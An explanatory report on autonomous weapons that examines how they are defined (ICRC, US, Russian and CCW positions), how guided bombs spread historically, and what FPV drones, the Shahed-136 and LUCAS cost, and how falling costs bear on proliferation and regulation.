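# How falling unit costs change the proliferation and governance of autonomous weapons

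## What are autonomous weapons, and what does their unit cost measure?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person decides where to send it, and its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. Some armed forces have had such weapons for decades, but accuracy has become cheaper. Guided weapons used to cost so much that few states owned many of them. Small drones that strike accurately now cost hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars, and the software that steers one to its target adds little to the price. Governments and researchers disagree about the consequences, partly because they use "autonomous" for different machines and "cost" for different sums.

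### Which weapons count as autonomous

The most widely shared definition of autonomous weapons comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to uphold the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once someone has activated it, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings (heat, movement, shape, a radar signal) match a general "target profile", such as the outline of a type of military vehicle. The person who launched it therefore cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The ICRC bases much of its case for new rules on this uncertainty.

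The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It also counts the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears. If mines count, cheap autonomous weapons are very old, and what is new is a cheap weapon that can tell a vehicle from a tree and fly to it. The definition excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined. This probably rules out many of the products that manufacturers sell as AI drones.

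American policy has nearly the same core. The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, excludes mines and any munition that an operator guides by hand. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. The wording may change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered a revision by early September 2026.

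Russia has proposed a much narrower definition. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance means munitions, so the definition plausibly excludes a drone that blows itself up on its target. It plausibly also excludes a weapon whose operator can call it back or draws the boundary of its search, since either could count as involvement.

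Suppose an army launches a small explosive drone towards a stretch of road, with software set to strike any armoured vehicle its camera detects. Under the ICRC definition, this is an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's proposed rules would limit its targets, flight time and area of operation, and keep it away from places where civilians are present. Under the Russian definition, it would very likely not be subject to any special rule. Russia's submission also opposes singling out "existing highly automated military systems" for immediate restriction. The choice of definition therefore determines whether a treaty would cover cheap weapons like this drone or only sophisticated robots that hardly anyone owns.

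Governments have found it convenient to define autonomous weapons narrowly. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) recall that Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had none and planned none. They also object to the broad definition, because it covers missile interceptors and mines and, with a little stretching, a chatbot that picks people online and posts messages at them. They propose keeping a broad base definition and adding qualifiers for each purpose. The broad base is better for questions about price, because the cheapest weapons tend to be the crudest and a narrow definition could exclude them.

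Diplomats have since moved towards the broad view. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus in Geneva. On 4 September 2026 its 128 parties agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft characterisation "workable and principled". The wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect while its human operator takes no part.

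According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He said a weapon does not count if it attacks a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as one particular formation. It does count if people specify only a class of target and the weapon selects which members of that class to strike.

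### From pilot to search

The simplest case is a first-person view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera and that usually destroys itself when it strikes. The pilot finds and chooses the target, then steers the drone all the way to it. If jamming or a low hill cuts the radio link in the last seconds, the drone will probably miss.

Terminal guidance handles the last seconds of a drone's flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way. Losing the link to the pilot then matters little, because the pilot has already chosen the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an American example, the Switchblade 600. Early versions of this loitering munition could pursue a selected target after losing contact, though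 operators flew them by hand until the final dive. Under the ICRC definition, a weapon like this is not autonomous.

Sellers use the label "last mile" autonomy for both guided and autonomous weapons, which makes the difference easy to miss. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of last mile autonomy. In one, the weapon makes the final selection itself within limits that people have set, as when an anti-ship missile picks one vessel out of a group. In the other, software takes over only if the link fails. A drone that loses its link is still a guided weapon if it continues to the truck its pilot marked, but it becomes an autonomous weapon, possibly without any change to its hardware, if it loses sight of that truck and looks for another. The Department of Defense drew the same line in an earlier version of its directive, which barred a semi-autonomous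 weapon with a broken link from selecting a target that no authorised operator had chosen.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also hard to draw when the target is a group. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group". In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets.

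Past this point, the weapon clearly searches for its own targets: it goes to an area, compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, and attacks a match. Israel's Harpy drone has done this against radars since the early 1990s. Radars are convenient targets because they emit a distinctive signal and seldom belong to civilians. Searching for vehicles by camera is harder. Searching for people is harder still because, as the ICRC stresses, a person's legal protection can change rapidly before a strike, for instance through surrender or injury. Wood and colleagues describe a further stage, full mission autonomy, in which a machine receives a broad goal and works out its own plan. Research on this stage centres on uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighter jets, which are expensive. Swarming, in which many drones coordinate with one another, is possible at almost any of these stages.

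A weapon's owner may also use it with less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole attack alone, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator approves each strike. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on what the owner permits. The CCW chair's reading, which is based only on capability, suits cheap drones better, because an owner can change a permission in software and nobody outside can see the change.

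Most of the evidence concerns drones that a person still aims. Going from terminal guidance to searching for its own targets takes a drone better software and perhaps a better processor, but the airframe and camera stay much the same. The price of a guided drone is therefore a reasonable guide to the hardware price of an autonomous one, but its hit rate is a poor guide to an autonomous drone's hit rate because it depends partly on the pilot picking a sensible target.

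### What the cheap drones replace

The word "drone" covers machines with little in common. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) suggest sorting them by the older weapon each one supplements or replaces, and by how easily an army can accept losing it.

At short range, an FPV drone can replace an artillery shell. It delivers a small explosive charge to a vehicle or trench and, unlike an ordinary shell, can follow a moving target. A one-way attack drone flies much further and explodes on arrival, so it can substitute for a cruise missile. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which has a range of up to 2,000 kilometres and which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It lacks a sophisticated missile's countermeasures, so Horowitz and Kahn judge it vulnerable unless it flies low or arrives in large numbers. Interceptor drones, which replace interceptor missiles, are small, cheap aircraft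 that chase and destroy incoming drones. Larger reusable drones such as Turkey's TB2 substitute for surveillance and attack aircraft, but they can cost millions of dollars each, which puts them outside the cheap class.

Whether a drone is cheap depends on which weapon it replaces. Horowitz and Kahn use a figure of $35,000 for a Shahed, which is far less than a cruise missile costs and far more than an artillery shell costs.

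### Unit cost, programme cost and cost per hit

Unit cost is the price of one more weapon, excluding development, crews and supporting systems. Programme cost is everything the owner spends to develop, buy and operate the weapon. Cost per hit is the unit cost divided by the probability that one weapon hits its target. If each drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit, and so spends *c*/*p*.

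The three measures can rank the same two weapons differently. In the invented figures below, drone A is a plain FPV drone and drone B is the same aircraft with terminal guidance.

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | $500 | $1,000 |
| Chance of a hit | 10% | 50% |
| Cost per hit | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Development, training and equipment | $5 million | $30 million |
| Programme cost for 5,000 hits | $30 million | $40 million |

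A has the lower purchase price, B has the lower cost per hit, and A has the lower total cost for a programme of this size. B becomes cheaper overall after a little over 8,300 hits, when its savings per hit have covered its larger fixed cost. An army should therefore prefer B only if it expects a long war. A group that can download or steal the guidance software avoids most of the $30 million, so for that group B is cheaper at almost any scale.

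By the same arithmetic, guidance that adds *g* to the unit cost *c* and raises the chance of a hit from *p* to *q* lowers the cost per hit whenever *q*/*p* is greater than 1 + *g*/*c*. In this example, guidance doubles the unit cost, so it has to more than double the hit rate, and it raises it fivefold. The required improvement can be large for a very cheap drone, since even a modest processor may be a large fraction of the price, but the same processor adds little to the price of a drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

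Cost per hit can also mislead, because *p* is not a fixed property of the weapon. If a defender shoots down four of every five drones that would otherwise have hit, the attacker's cost per hit rises fivefold while the unit cost stays the same. A hit also may not destroy the target, since a tank may survive several small warheads.

Published prices deserve some suspicion. Horowitz and Kahn put the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and, later in the same article, at $35,000, the midpoint of that range. Estimates that differ more widely usually measure different things. A production cost includes parts, labour and perhaps a share of the cost of the factory. An export price adds the seller's profit and sometimes training, spare parts or a licence to build more. A buyer under sanctions may also pay more because it has no other supplier.

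Currency can matter as much. If a government holds its official exchange rate far from the market rate, the same bill for parts converts to very different dollar amounts at the two rates. Some quoted prices also leave out the warhead, because soldiers add the explosive themselves. Together, these accounting differences may fully explain a gap of a third between the prices of two weapons, but usually not a tenfold gap.

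### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for the use of cheap, accurate, increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. Armies used to trade precision against numbers. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains why precision was once so hard to acquire. A state needed satellites or aircraft to find targets, accurate munitions, and platforms to carry them. Much of this was very expensive, and making the parts work together took highly trained people and a doctrine that suited the equipment. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that better manufacturing, commercial satellites, AI and the spread of knowledge about guidance have now put "the basics of precision strike" within reach of both states and non-state groups.

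Price is only one of those old barriers. A cheap drone does not come with a battle network (the sensors, communications and command systems that find targets and direct weapons to them) or with people who know how to use one. Commercial satellite images and small scouting drones fill part of the gap, though how much is open to dispute. Horowitz and Schwartz also argue that the United States should buy more such weapons, a subject related to Horowitz's Pentagon job from 2022 to 2024. That is no reason to dismiss their argument, but the phrase "the basics" deserves scrutiny.

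The full claim is that a lower price puts accurate weapons in more hands and makes them harder to defend against, trace and restrict. Some of these effects can occur without the others. Spread depends on programme cost and skill at least as much as on unit cost. Defence depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what a defender spends to stop a weapon with what the attacker paid for it. Tracing gets harder if many armies and groups own the same model, and restriction gets harder if the components are dual-use, meaning that civilians buy them as well as militaries.

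Autonomy could affect all of these even if it didn't change the price. A drone that finds its own target needs no skilled pilot or control link. Without that link, defenders have no control signal to jam and investigators have none to trace to whoever launched the drone.

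## Did precision weapons spread when they became cheaper?

Guided bombs were cheap long before they were common, so a low price was not enough to spread accurate weapons quickly. The United States had a guided bomb that cost about $3,000 in 1968, but its air force took more than two decades to commit to such bombs. In 2013 the United States was still almost the only country able to find and hit moving targets far from home. In nearly all of this history, people chose the targets and aimed the weapons, so it applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy.

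### Bombs per target, 1944 to 1972

In 1943, half the bombs from American bombers landed more than 1,200 feet from the aim point, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010), so destroying a target took many aircraft. Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Precision Strike* (2015) gives an average of 1,000 B-17 sorties and nearly 2.5 million pounds of bombs for a significant German target in 1944. Federation of American Scientists' *What's New With Smart Weapons* gives a much lower figure for the same year, 108 B-17s and 648 bombs for a point target. The two figures probably assume different targets and levels of damage, and neither is a careful measurement. By either figure, most of the cost of destroying a target must have been in aircraft, fuel and crews, so cost per hit, which counts only the weapon, understates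 how much accuracy saves.

The Thanh Hoa bridge, or Dragon's Jaw, was exceptionally hard to destroy. It carried the only railway into the southern part of North Vietnam, and its central pillar was 16 feet of reinforced concrete. On 3 April 1965, 31 American fighter-bombers attacked it, half with ordinary bombs and half with Bullpups, missiles that a pilot steered by radio with a joystick. The Bullpups had small warheads, and one pilot said they "bounced off". The next day 46 aircraft hit the bridge with about 300 bombs and did no better. By 1972 the Air Force and Navy had flown 871 sorties against it and lost 11 aircraft.

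On 13 May 1972, F-4 fighters attacked with 26 laser-guided bombs and knocked the bridge's western span off its abutment. The bombs cost roughly $4,000 each, or about $100,000 in total, far less than any one of the lost aircraft. Accuracy was only part of the reason the attack succeeded, since several of the bombs weighed 3,000 pounds and the Bullpups had been ineffective even though they were also guided.

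The laser-guided bomb was cheap because most of it already existed. Weldon Word, an engineer at Texas Instruments, designed a kit that bolted onto a standard bomb. Only the seeker was new; the fin controls came from an anti-radar missile. One aircraft kept a laser on the target, the seeker detected the reflected light, and the fins steered the bomb towards it. In combat tests in 1968, the 2,000-pound version landed an average of 20 feet from the aim point, and one in four was a direct hit. The Navy's television-guided Walleye cost more than ten times as much.

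Four years later the hit rate had roughly doubled. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) cites a declassified Air Force analysis of nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs dropped between February 1972 and February 1973. More than 5,100 hit directly, and half of another 4,000 landed within 25 feet of the target. At $4,000 a bomb, a direct hit cost a little over $8,000. Television-guided bombs averaged $17,000 by then, so even if every one had hit, each hit would have cost about twice as much. An Air Force study rated laser-guided bombs 20 to 40 times as effective as unguided ones against soft targets, and 100 to 200 times as effective against very hard targets.

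Guided weapons spread slowly despite their effectiveness. Guided munitions of every kind made up less than 1 per cent of what American aircraft dropped in Vietnam and only 8 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War. One reason was a shortage of suitable equipment. The base that flew the 1972 missions had seven aircraft with the modern laser pod and twelve with an older device that was too dangerous to use around Hanoi. Laser guidance also needed clear air, and cloud had prevented its use in an attack on the same bridge two weeks earlier.

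*Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) also attributes the slow adoption of guided bombs to fighter pilots' pride in their dive-bombing skill. Pilots found reasons to ignore a bomb that made that skill less important, and the Air Force embraced guided bombs wholeheartedly only after the Gulf War. It already had the money, the factories and the combat results before then, so price can hardly explain the delay.

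### A bomb kit with a price ceiling

During the Gulf War, dust and cloud blocked the laser beams used to guide bombs, and many aircraft could not carry laser-guided bombs. Most of what American aircraft dropped was still unguided. In May 1991 the US Air Force's chief of staff, Merrill McPeak, asked for a guided bomb that would work in any weather. The result was the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates using inertial sensors and Global Positioning System (GPS) signals.

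McPeak refused to pay more than $40,000 per kit. *The JDAM Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) describes how the price came down. Congress had made the programme a test of procurement reform, so contractors could use commercial parts and skip much of the usual paperwork. McDonnell Douglas promised its suppliers long contracts in return for low prices and designed the kit for easy manufacture before winning the competition. The kit's estimated cost halved in 18 months, and the final figure was $18,000.

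The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2019) provides the data to calculate the price after that. Each figure below is the Air Force's spending on tail kits divided by the number it ordered, excluding the costs of the bomb, development and support.

| Fiscal year | Kits ordered by the Air Force | Cost per kit | Cost in 1995 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 937 | $17,700 | $16,800 |
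| 2001 | 8,904 | $21,300 | $19,200 |
| 2006 | 8,205 | $24,500 | $19,600 |
| 2011 | 14,551 | $24,100 | $17,800 |
| 2016 | 29,439 | $21,600 | $14,600 |
| 2018 | 35,106 | $24,200 | $15,700 |

After inflation, a JDAM guidance kit cost only about 6 per cent less in 2018 than in 1997, although the Air Force was ordering 37 times as many. Nearly all the saving came at the design stage. Demand rose afterwards. B-2 bombers used 652 JDAMs over Kosovo in 1999, almost the whole first production lot, and 98 per cent hit their targets. In Afghanistan in late 2001, American forces used about half of their roughly 10,000 kits in nine weeks. Output rose from 750 kits a month to 5,000 by 2003, then fell, and later recovered to 45,000 a year.

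The Department of Defense lists sales of the kit to more than two dozen other governments between 2000 and 2018, including Chile, Morocco, Pakistan and Indonesia. Belgium, an established customer, paid close to the American price in 2018, about $21,000 each for 396 kits. New customers paid far more because they also had to adapt their aircraft, so the kit itself was a minor part of what a small air force spent to be able to use it. Greece paid $21.9 million in 2007 for 100 kits with integration support, or $219,000 per kit. Chile bought 12 kits in 2002, with integration and test equipment, for $250,000 each.

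The US government had to approve each of these sales, so the list cannot show who would have bought JDAMs in an open market. States with an arms industry, at least, could get around an American refusal by making their own kits. Israel and Turkey make broadly comparable ones, as Armament Research Services' *Guidance kits for Mark 80 series air-delivered bombs* notes.

### Watts's puzzle

By the 2010s, guided bombs had spread a good deal, but long-range precision strike had not. In 1993 Andrew Marshall, head of the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, speculated that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach" in war. Many American analysts assumed that rivals would copy it quickly, as the Soviet Union had copied the atomic bomb within four years. Twenty years later, Watts, who had served two tours in Marshall's office, found that it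 was still "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military".

Watts calls a strike "long-range" if it needs a battle network that can find a target and direct a weapon to it almost immediately, regardless of the distance involved. A stealth aircraft's bombing of a Baghdad telephone exchange in 1991 counts as short-range because planners had located the building beforehand. When a drone crew in Nevada kills a Taliban commander with a short-range missile, the strike counts as long-range because it depends on sensors, satellite links and quick decisions.

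His first explanation is need. The United States had commitments around the world and spent the decade after 2001 hunting individual insurgents. Russia, Britain and France had the technical ability, but Russia lacked both the money and a pressing reason, and Britain and France chose not to pay. The argument is hard to test, because one can say that almost any state that held back had no need. China fits it reasonably well, though. By 2012 it had 1,000 to 1,200 short-range ballistic missiles, enough to threaten Taiwan, but only 75 to 100 of the longer-range DF-21.

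The second explanation, the difficulty of building battle networks, is better supported. In 1991 American forces had almost no success destroying Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when nearby aircrews saw one fire. They had accurate bombs and control of the air, but could not get a launcher's location to a weapon before the launcher moved. Cheap guidance kits also depend on correct target information. During the Kosovo campaign, five JDAMs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken its coordinates for those of an arms agency.

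Watts added a third explanation later in 2013, in *Precision Strike*, published in The National Interest. Guidance had made accuracy independent of distance, but cost still rose steeply with range. A long-range JASSM-ER cruise missile cost more than 50 times as much as a JDAM. Even the United States used long-range cruise missiles sparingly. They made up 3 per cent of the 53,700 guided weapons that its aircraft and ships fired or dropped in four air campaigns between 1991 and 2003.

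Horowitz and Schwartz later tested the monopoly against data by scoring countries on eight technologies, including cruise missiles, submarines, satellites and guided munitions. They found a strong American lead since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis also suggests that the lead itself discouraged rivals, because states that could not hope to match it invested in other ways of fighting. The scores measure sophistication, through factors such as range, payload and speed, and ignore quantity. That suits the old monopoly, but a state with ten thousand crude but accurate drones would score low.

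By contrast, Watts predicted that simpler guided rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles would spread widely within a decade and eventually reach groups such as Hezbollah, because they were cheap, easy to use and available from many sellers. About ten countries made such weapons, which can hit a port, an airbase or a large body of troops without a battle network. His best example was an American guidance kit that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. It had a target price of under $3,000 and cut the typical miss at 30 kilometres from 260 metres to 30 metres.

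Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, had already argued that precision weapons were reaching other countries and non-state groups and that the American advantage would erode. He and Watts disagree less than it seems, because accurate weapons could spread without the networks needed for the most demanding strikes.

The prediction about armed groups has turned out roughly right, though not in the way expected. *The impact of precision strike technology* (Mutschler, Bales and Meininghaus, 2024) examines Islamic State and the Houthis in Yemen as cases of non-state forces acquiring precision strike technology, specifically missiles and armed drones. The Houthis also had Iranian designs, so low price was not their only advantage.

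### Which states acquired smart bombs

*Who Gets Smart?* (Kahn and Horowitz, 2023) is the most direct test of why guided bombs spread. Kahn and Horowitz built a dataset of smart bombs covering 1960 to 2017 and used it to test several possible causes of adoption. The dataset excludes missiles, as The Economist notes in *Smart bombs have gone global* (2021), so it provides little evidence about the long-range monopoly Watts describes.

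Kahn and Horowitz find that states facing threats from abroad or from armed opponents at home are more likely to acquire smart bombs. This effect depends on regime type and on a state's readiness to ratify treaties on the law of war. The researchers treat ratification as a rough sign that a government wants accurate bombs partly to avoid killing civilians. They also describe GDP per capita and economic capacity as apparently fundamental to adoption.

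The wealth result may mean that price held poorer states back, but the relevant price is probably that of a modern air force. Rich states are more likely to have suitable aircraft, trained crews and maintenance, and we cannot use GDP per capita to separate the effect of those from the effect of a kit's cost. Greece's and Chile's bills suggest that the kit was the smaller obstacle.

Price had some effect on which weapons militaries used and how many they bought. The coalition bombing Islamic State attributed the Iraqi air force's use of unguided bombs partly to the cost of guidance kits, according to The Economist's *Why is Israel using so many dumb bombs in Gaza*. The American plans that Watts tabulates called for 232,875 JDAMs at about $27,000 each, development included, and 2,531 JASSM-ERs at $1.48 million each. The Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,388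 to 7,508 when the cost rose sharply.

Order size also affects unit cost, because these unit costs include a share of development costs, which is larger when fewer weapons are ordered. Even so, price seems to have had more influence on the size of arsenals than on which states had guided weapons at all.

### The barriers that drones remove

If the guidance kit was seldom the main obstacle, a cheaper kit would not have changed much. Drones are a bigger change because they also remove the need for some of the expensive equipment used with the kit, most clearly the aircraft. A JDAM has no engine, so a plane has to carry it to within about 15 miles of the target, and the United States had some 2,600 fighters and attack aircraft to do that. A one-way attack drone doesn't need a plane to carry it because it flies to the target under its own power.

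Drones also weaken the link between range and cost. A Shahed-136 costs about a fortieth as much as a JASSM-ER and can fly more than twice as far. But it is slower, easier to shoot down and has a much smaller warhead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* reports that the United States nonetheless reverse-engineered the Shahed to make its LUCAS drone, which was first used in combat against Iran.

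Satellite navigation was also becoming less of a barrier before cheap drones arrived. In 2007 Watts thought the annual cost of maintaining GPS largely explained the American monopoly, because no other state could afford an equivalent. By 2013 Russia had restored its own system, and China and Europe were building theirs. Anyone with a receiver can use these signals, so a drone maker avoids one of the largest costs of the original system.

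Drones are also easier to produce. The United States worried about running out of JDAMs in both 1999 and 2001, and Watts warned that a country without its own factories would depend on foreign suppliers in any long war. According to Horowitz and Schwartz, Ukraine could make four million drones a year by late 2024. Most of those drones cannot do what a JDAM does, but no country of Ukraine's wealth could have built anywhere near that many guided bombs and the aircraft to drop them.

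Drones only partly remove the barrier of needing a battle network. Within a few kilometres of the front, an FPV pilot and perhaps one scouting drone can replace much of the network. At long range, a basic Shahed flies to coordinates chosen before launch. That works against power stations and airbases, but hitting those never required a battle network. Moving targets hundreds of kilometres away are still hard to hit.

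Autonomy could make targets easier to find and identify, and the Pentagon once funded a weapon for this purpose. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was a flying munition of about 100 pounds, designed to search 50 to 100 square kilometres with a laser sensor, identify targets such as missile launchers and attack them. It could have helped against mobile Scud launchers, because whoever launched it needed only a rough location for the target. The Air Force decided against producing it, which Watts attributes to qualms about losing human oversight. The Army took over a version and cancelled that programme in 2010.

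One of the few cheap autonomous weapons in this history never entered service, and the Air Force gave up on it for a reason other than price. Watts doubted that other countries would necessarily share the Air Force's qualms. Such a weapon would not replace the whole network, since someone would still have to know which 100 square kilometres to search.

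## What do attack drones and their autonomy cost today?

In late 2025 Ukrainian army units could buy an FPV drone with terminal guidance for about $450, and the guidance made up perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the price. The American military pays $3,500 to $4,500 for an FPV drone and buys the warhead separately. A Shahed-136 probably costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. People choose the targets for almost all of these drones, so these prices are only a rough indication of what autonomous weapons cost.

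### FPV drones

The most reliable Ukrainian figures are list prices. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy announced an FPV drone with a built-in guidance module for 18,500 hryvnias. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, converts this to $382, but the exchange rate used elsewhere in the article gives about $448. A similar drone, the Lupynis-10, sells for 20,500 hryvnias, or $480, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. It is unclear whether either price includes the explosive charge.

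American drones cost several times as much. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that the Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 FPV drones from the start-up Neros, or roughly $2,125 each. The Pentagon's largest purchase of this kind is the Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025. It has four competitions, called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the entrants' drones. The Pentagon announces prices and quantities in advance so that companies know what a win is worth.

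The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan to pay $5,000 per drone for the first 30,000 and $2,300 in the last round, when the order would reach 150,000. By June 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) was giving a final price of "approximately $3,000".

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued for the second round, fixes the price at $4,500 for a drone that can strike up to 20 kilometres away and $3,500 for one that attacks inside buildings, trenches and tunnels. The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 of each, so the average price is $4,000, a fifth less than in the first round. If the price fell by the same percentage each round, from $5,000 to $3,000 over four rounds, it would be about $4,200 in the second, so the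 programme is roughly on its revised schedule.

The drones have also improved. Only 24 per cent of those in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometres, but all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

However, each munition costs another $3,250, nearly as much as the close-quarters drone that carries it. The Pentagon requires munitions for at least 60 per cent of the drones, which brings the average cost to about $5,950 per drone. If the first round's $5,000 included a munition, which is unclear, armed drones have become more expensive. The programme's planned spending per drone has also risen, from about $2,900 ($1 billion for about 340,000 drones) to nearly $5,500 ($1.1 billion for just over 200,000).

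American drones cost more than Ukrainian ones partly because the American price also covers a set of ground equipment for every 20 drones, spare parts, night vision for a fifth of the drones and some training. The rest of the gap probably comes from labour and parts, since American suppliers cannot use the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on.

Those components are also delaying deliveries. By 25 August 2026, more than five months after the first Gauntlet, the winners had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, attributes the delay to a shortage of parts that comply with American law. The Department of War said in June that it had ordered 30,000 drones, but the programme's website listed only 20,000 that month, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’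 push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). American firms can evidently build an FPV drone for a few thousand dollars, but they have not yet built them in numbers close to Ukraine's.

### The Shahed-136, the Geran-2 and LUCAS

Most analysts put the cost of a Shahed-136, or the Geran-2 that Russia builds from the same design, at around $35,000. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses this figure but warns that estimates vary. Leaked documents about Russia's original deal with Iran show a much higher negotiated price of $193,000 each for an order of 6,000.

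Both figures could be right, since the $193,000 was an export price to a buyer under sanctions. Russia now makes the drone itself and, according to Horowitz and Kahn, has advertised a goal of up to 1,000 a day in 2026, so its production cost matters more than the export price. Outsiders can only estimate that cost, and newer jet-powered Gerans are more expensive.

The dispute over the Shahed's unit cost matters because, according to CSIS, fewer than 10 per cent of Shaheds hit their target. At $35,000 each, a hit costs Russia at least $350,000. That is well below the $1.48 million price of an American JASSM-ER cruise missile, although the missile has a much larger warhead. At $193,000 each, a hit would cost more than $1.9 million, which is more than the price of the missile.

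The American copy, LUCAS, went through Pentagon acquisition in 18 months. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in* (Simkins, 2026) reports that American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026. Defense.info's *From Red Sea Defense to Epic Fury* puts its price at roughly $30,000 to $40,000, depending on the variant. Robotics Press' *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* gives an advertised price of $35,000 and a reported maximum of $55,000, and notes that no public contract confirms either figure.

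Later announcements do not establish the price. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that in March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce LUCAS. By November, the Pentagon had delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones that year to its forces in the Middle East. But the official release, reprinted in Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), does not specify how many were LUCAS, and its $782 million total also covers some uncrewed boats and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems.

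Resistance to jamming may raise the price considerably. In November 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for long-range attack drones that can fly without GPS. *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones* (Faisal, 2026) reports price caps of $130,000 for ranges up to 600 nautical miles and $250,000 for longer ranges. The winners may charge less, but the caps are several times the price of LUCAS.

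The prices below cover different things, so they support only rough comparisons.

| Drone | Date | Price each | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyriy-10 FPV with terminal guidance | September 2025 | $448 | List price | Hubina |
| Lupynis-10 FPV with terminal guidance | Around the end of 2025 | $480 | List price | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| Neros Archer FPV, Marine Corps order | By 2026 | $2,125 | Contract value divided by quantity | Inside Unmanned Systems |
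| Drone Dominance, first round | Early 2026 | $5,000 | Planned price | U.S. Army |
| Drone Dominance, second round | April 2026 | $3,500 or $4,500, plus $3,250 per munition | Fixed price | S2MARTS |
| Drone Dominance, last round | June 2026 | About $3,000 (originally $2,300) | Target | Department of War |
| Shahed-136 | March 2026 | $20,000–50,000 | Outside estimate | Horowitz and Kahn |
| LUCAS | 2026 | $30,000–40,000 | Press estimate | Defense.info |

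### Why they cost so little

Nearly all the savings on the JDAM bomb kit came at the design stage, and the same seems true of drones. Drone designers leave out many features, such as the countermeasures on a modern cruise missile. The FPV drone that won the first Gauntlet came from the British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner, SkyFall. In Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), a Skycutter representative calls many rival entries "quite overengineered".

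Most of the parts in attack drones are commercial. The makers of small motors, batteries and cameras can spread their costs over a huge civilian market, whereas a seeker made for one missile has a single customer who must pay for all of its development. LUCAS also uses commercial-grade engines and electronics. Defense.info says LUCAS's open design lets several companies build compatible versions, which should keep any one of them from charging too much.

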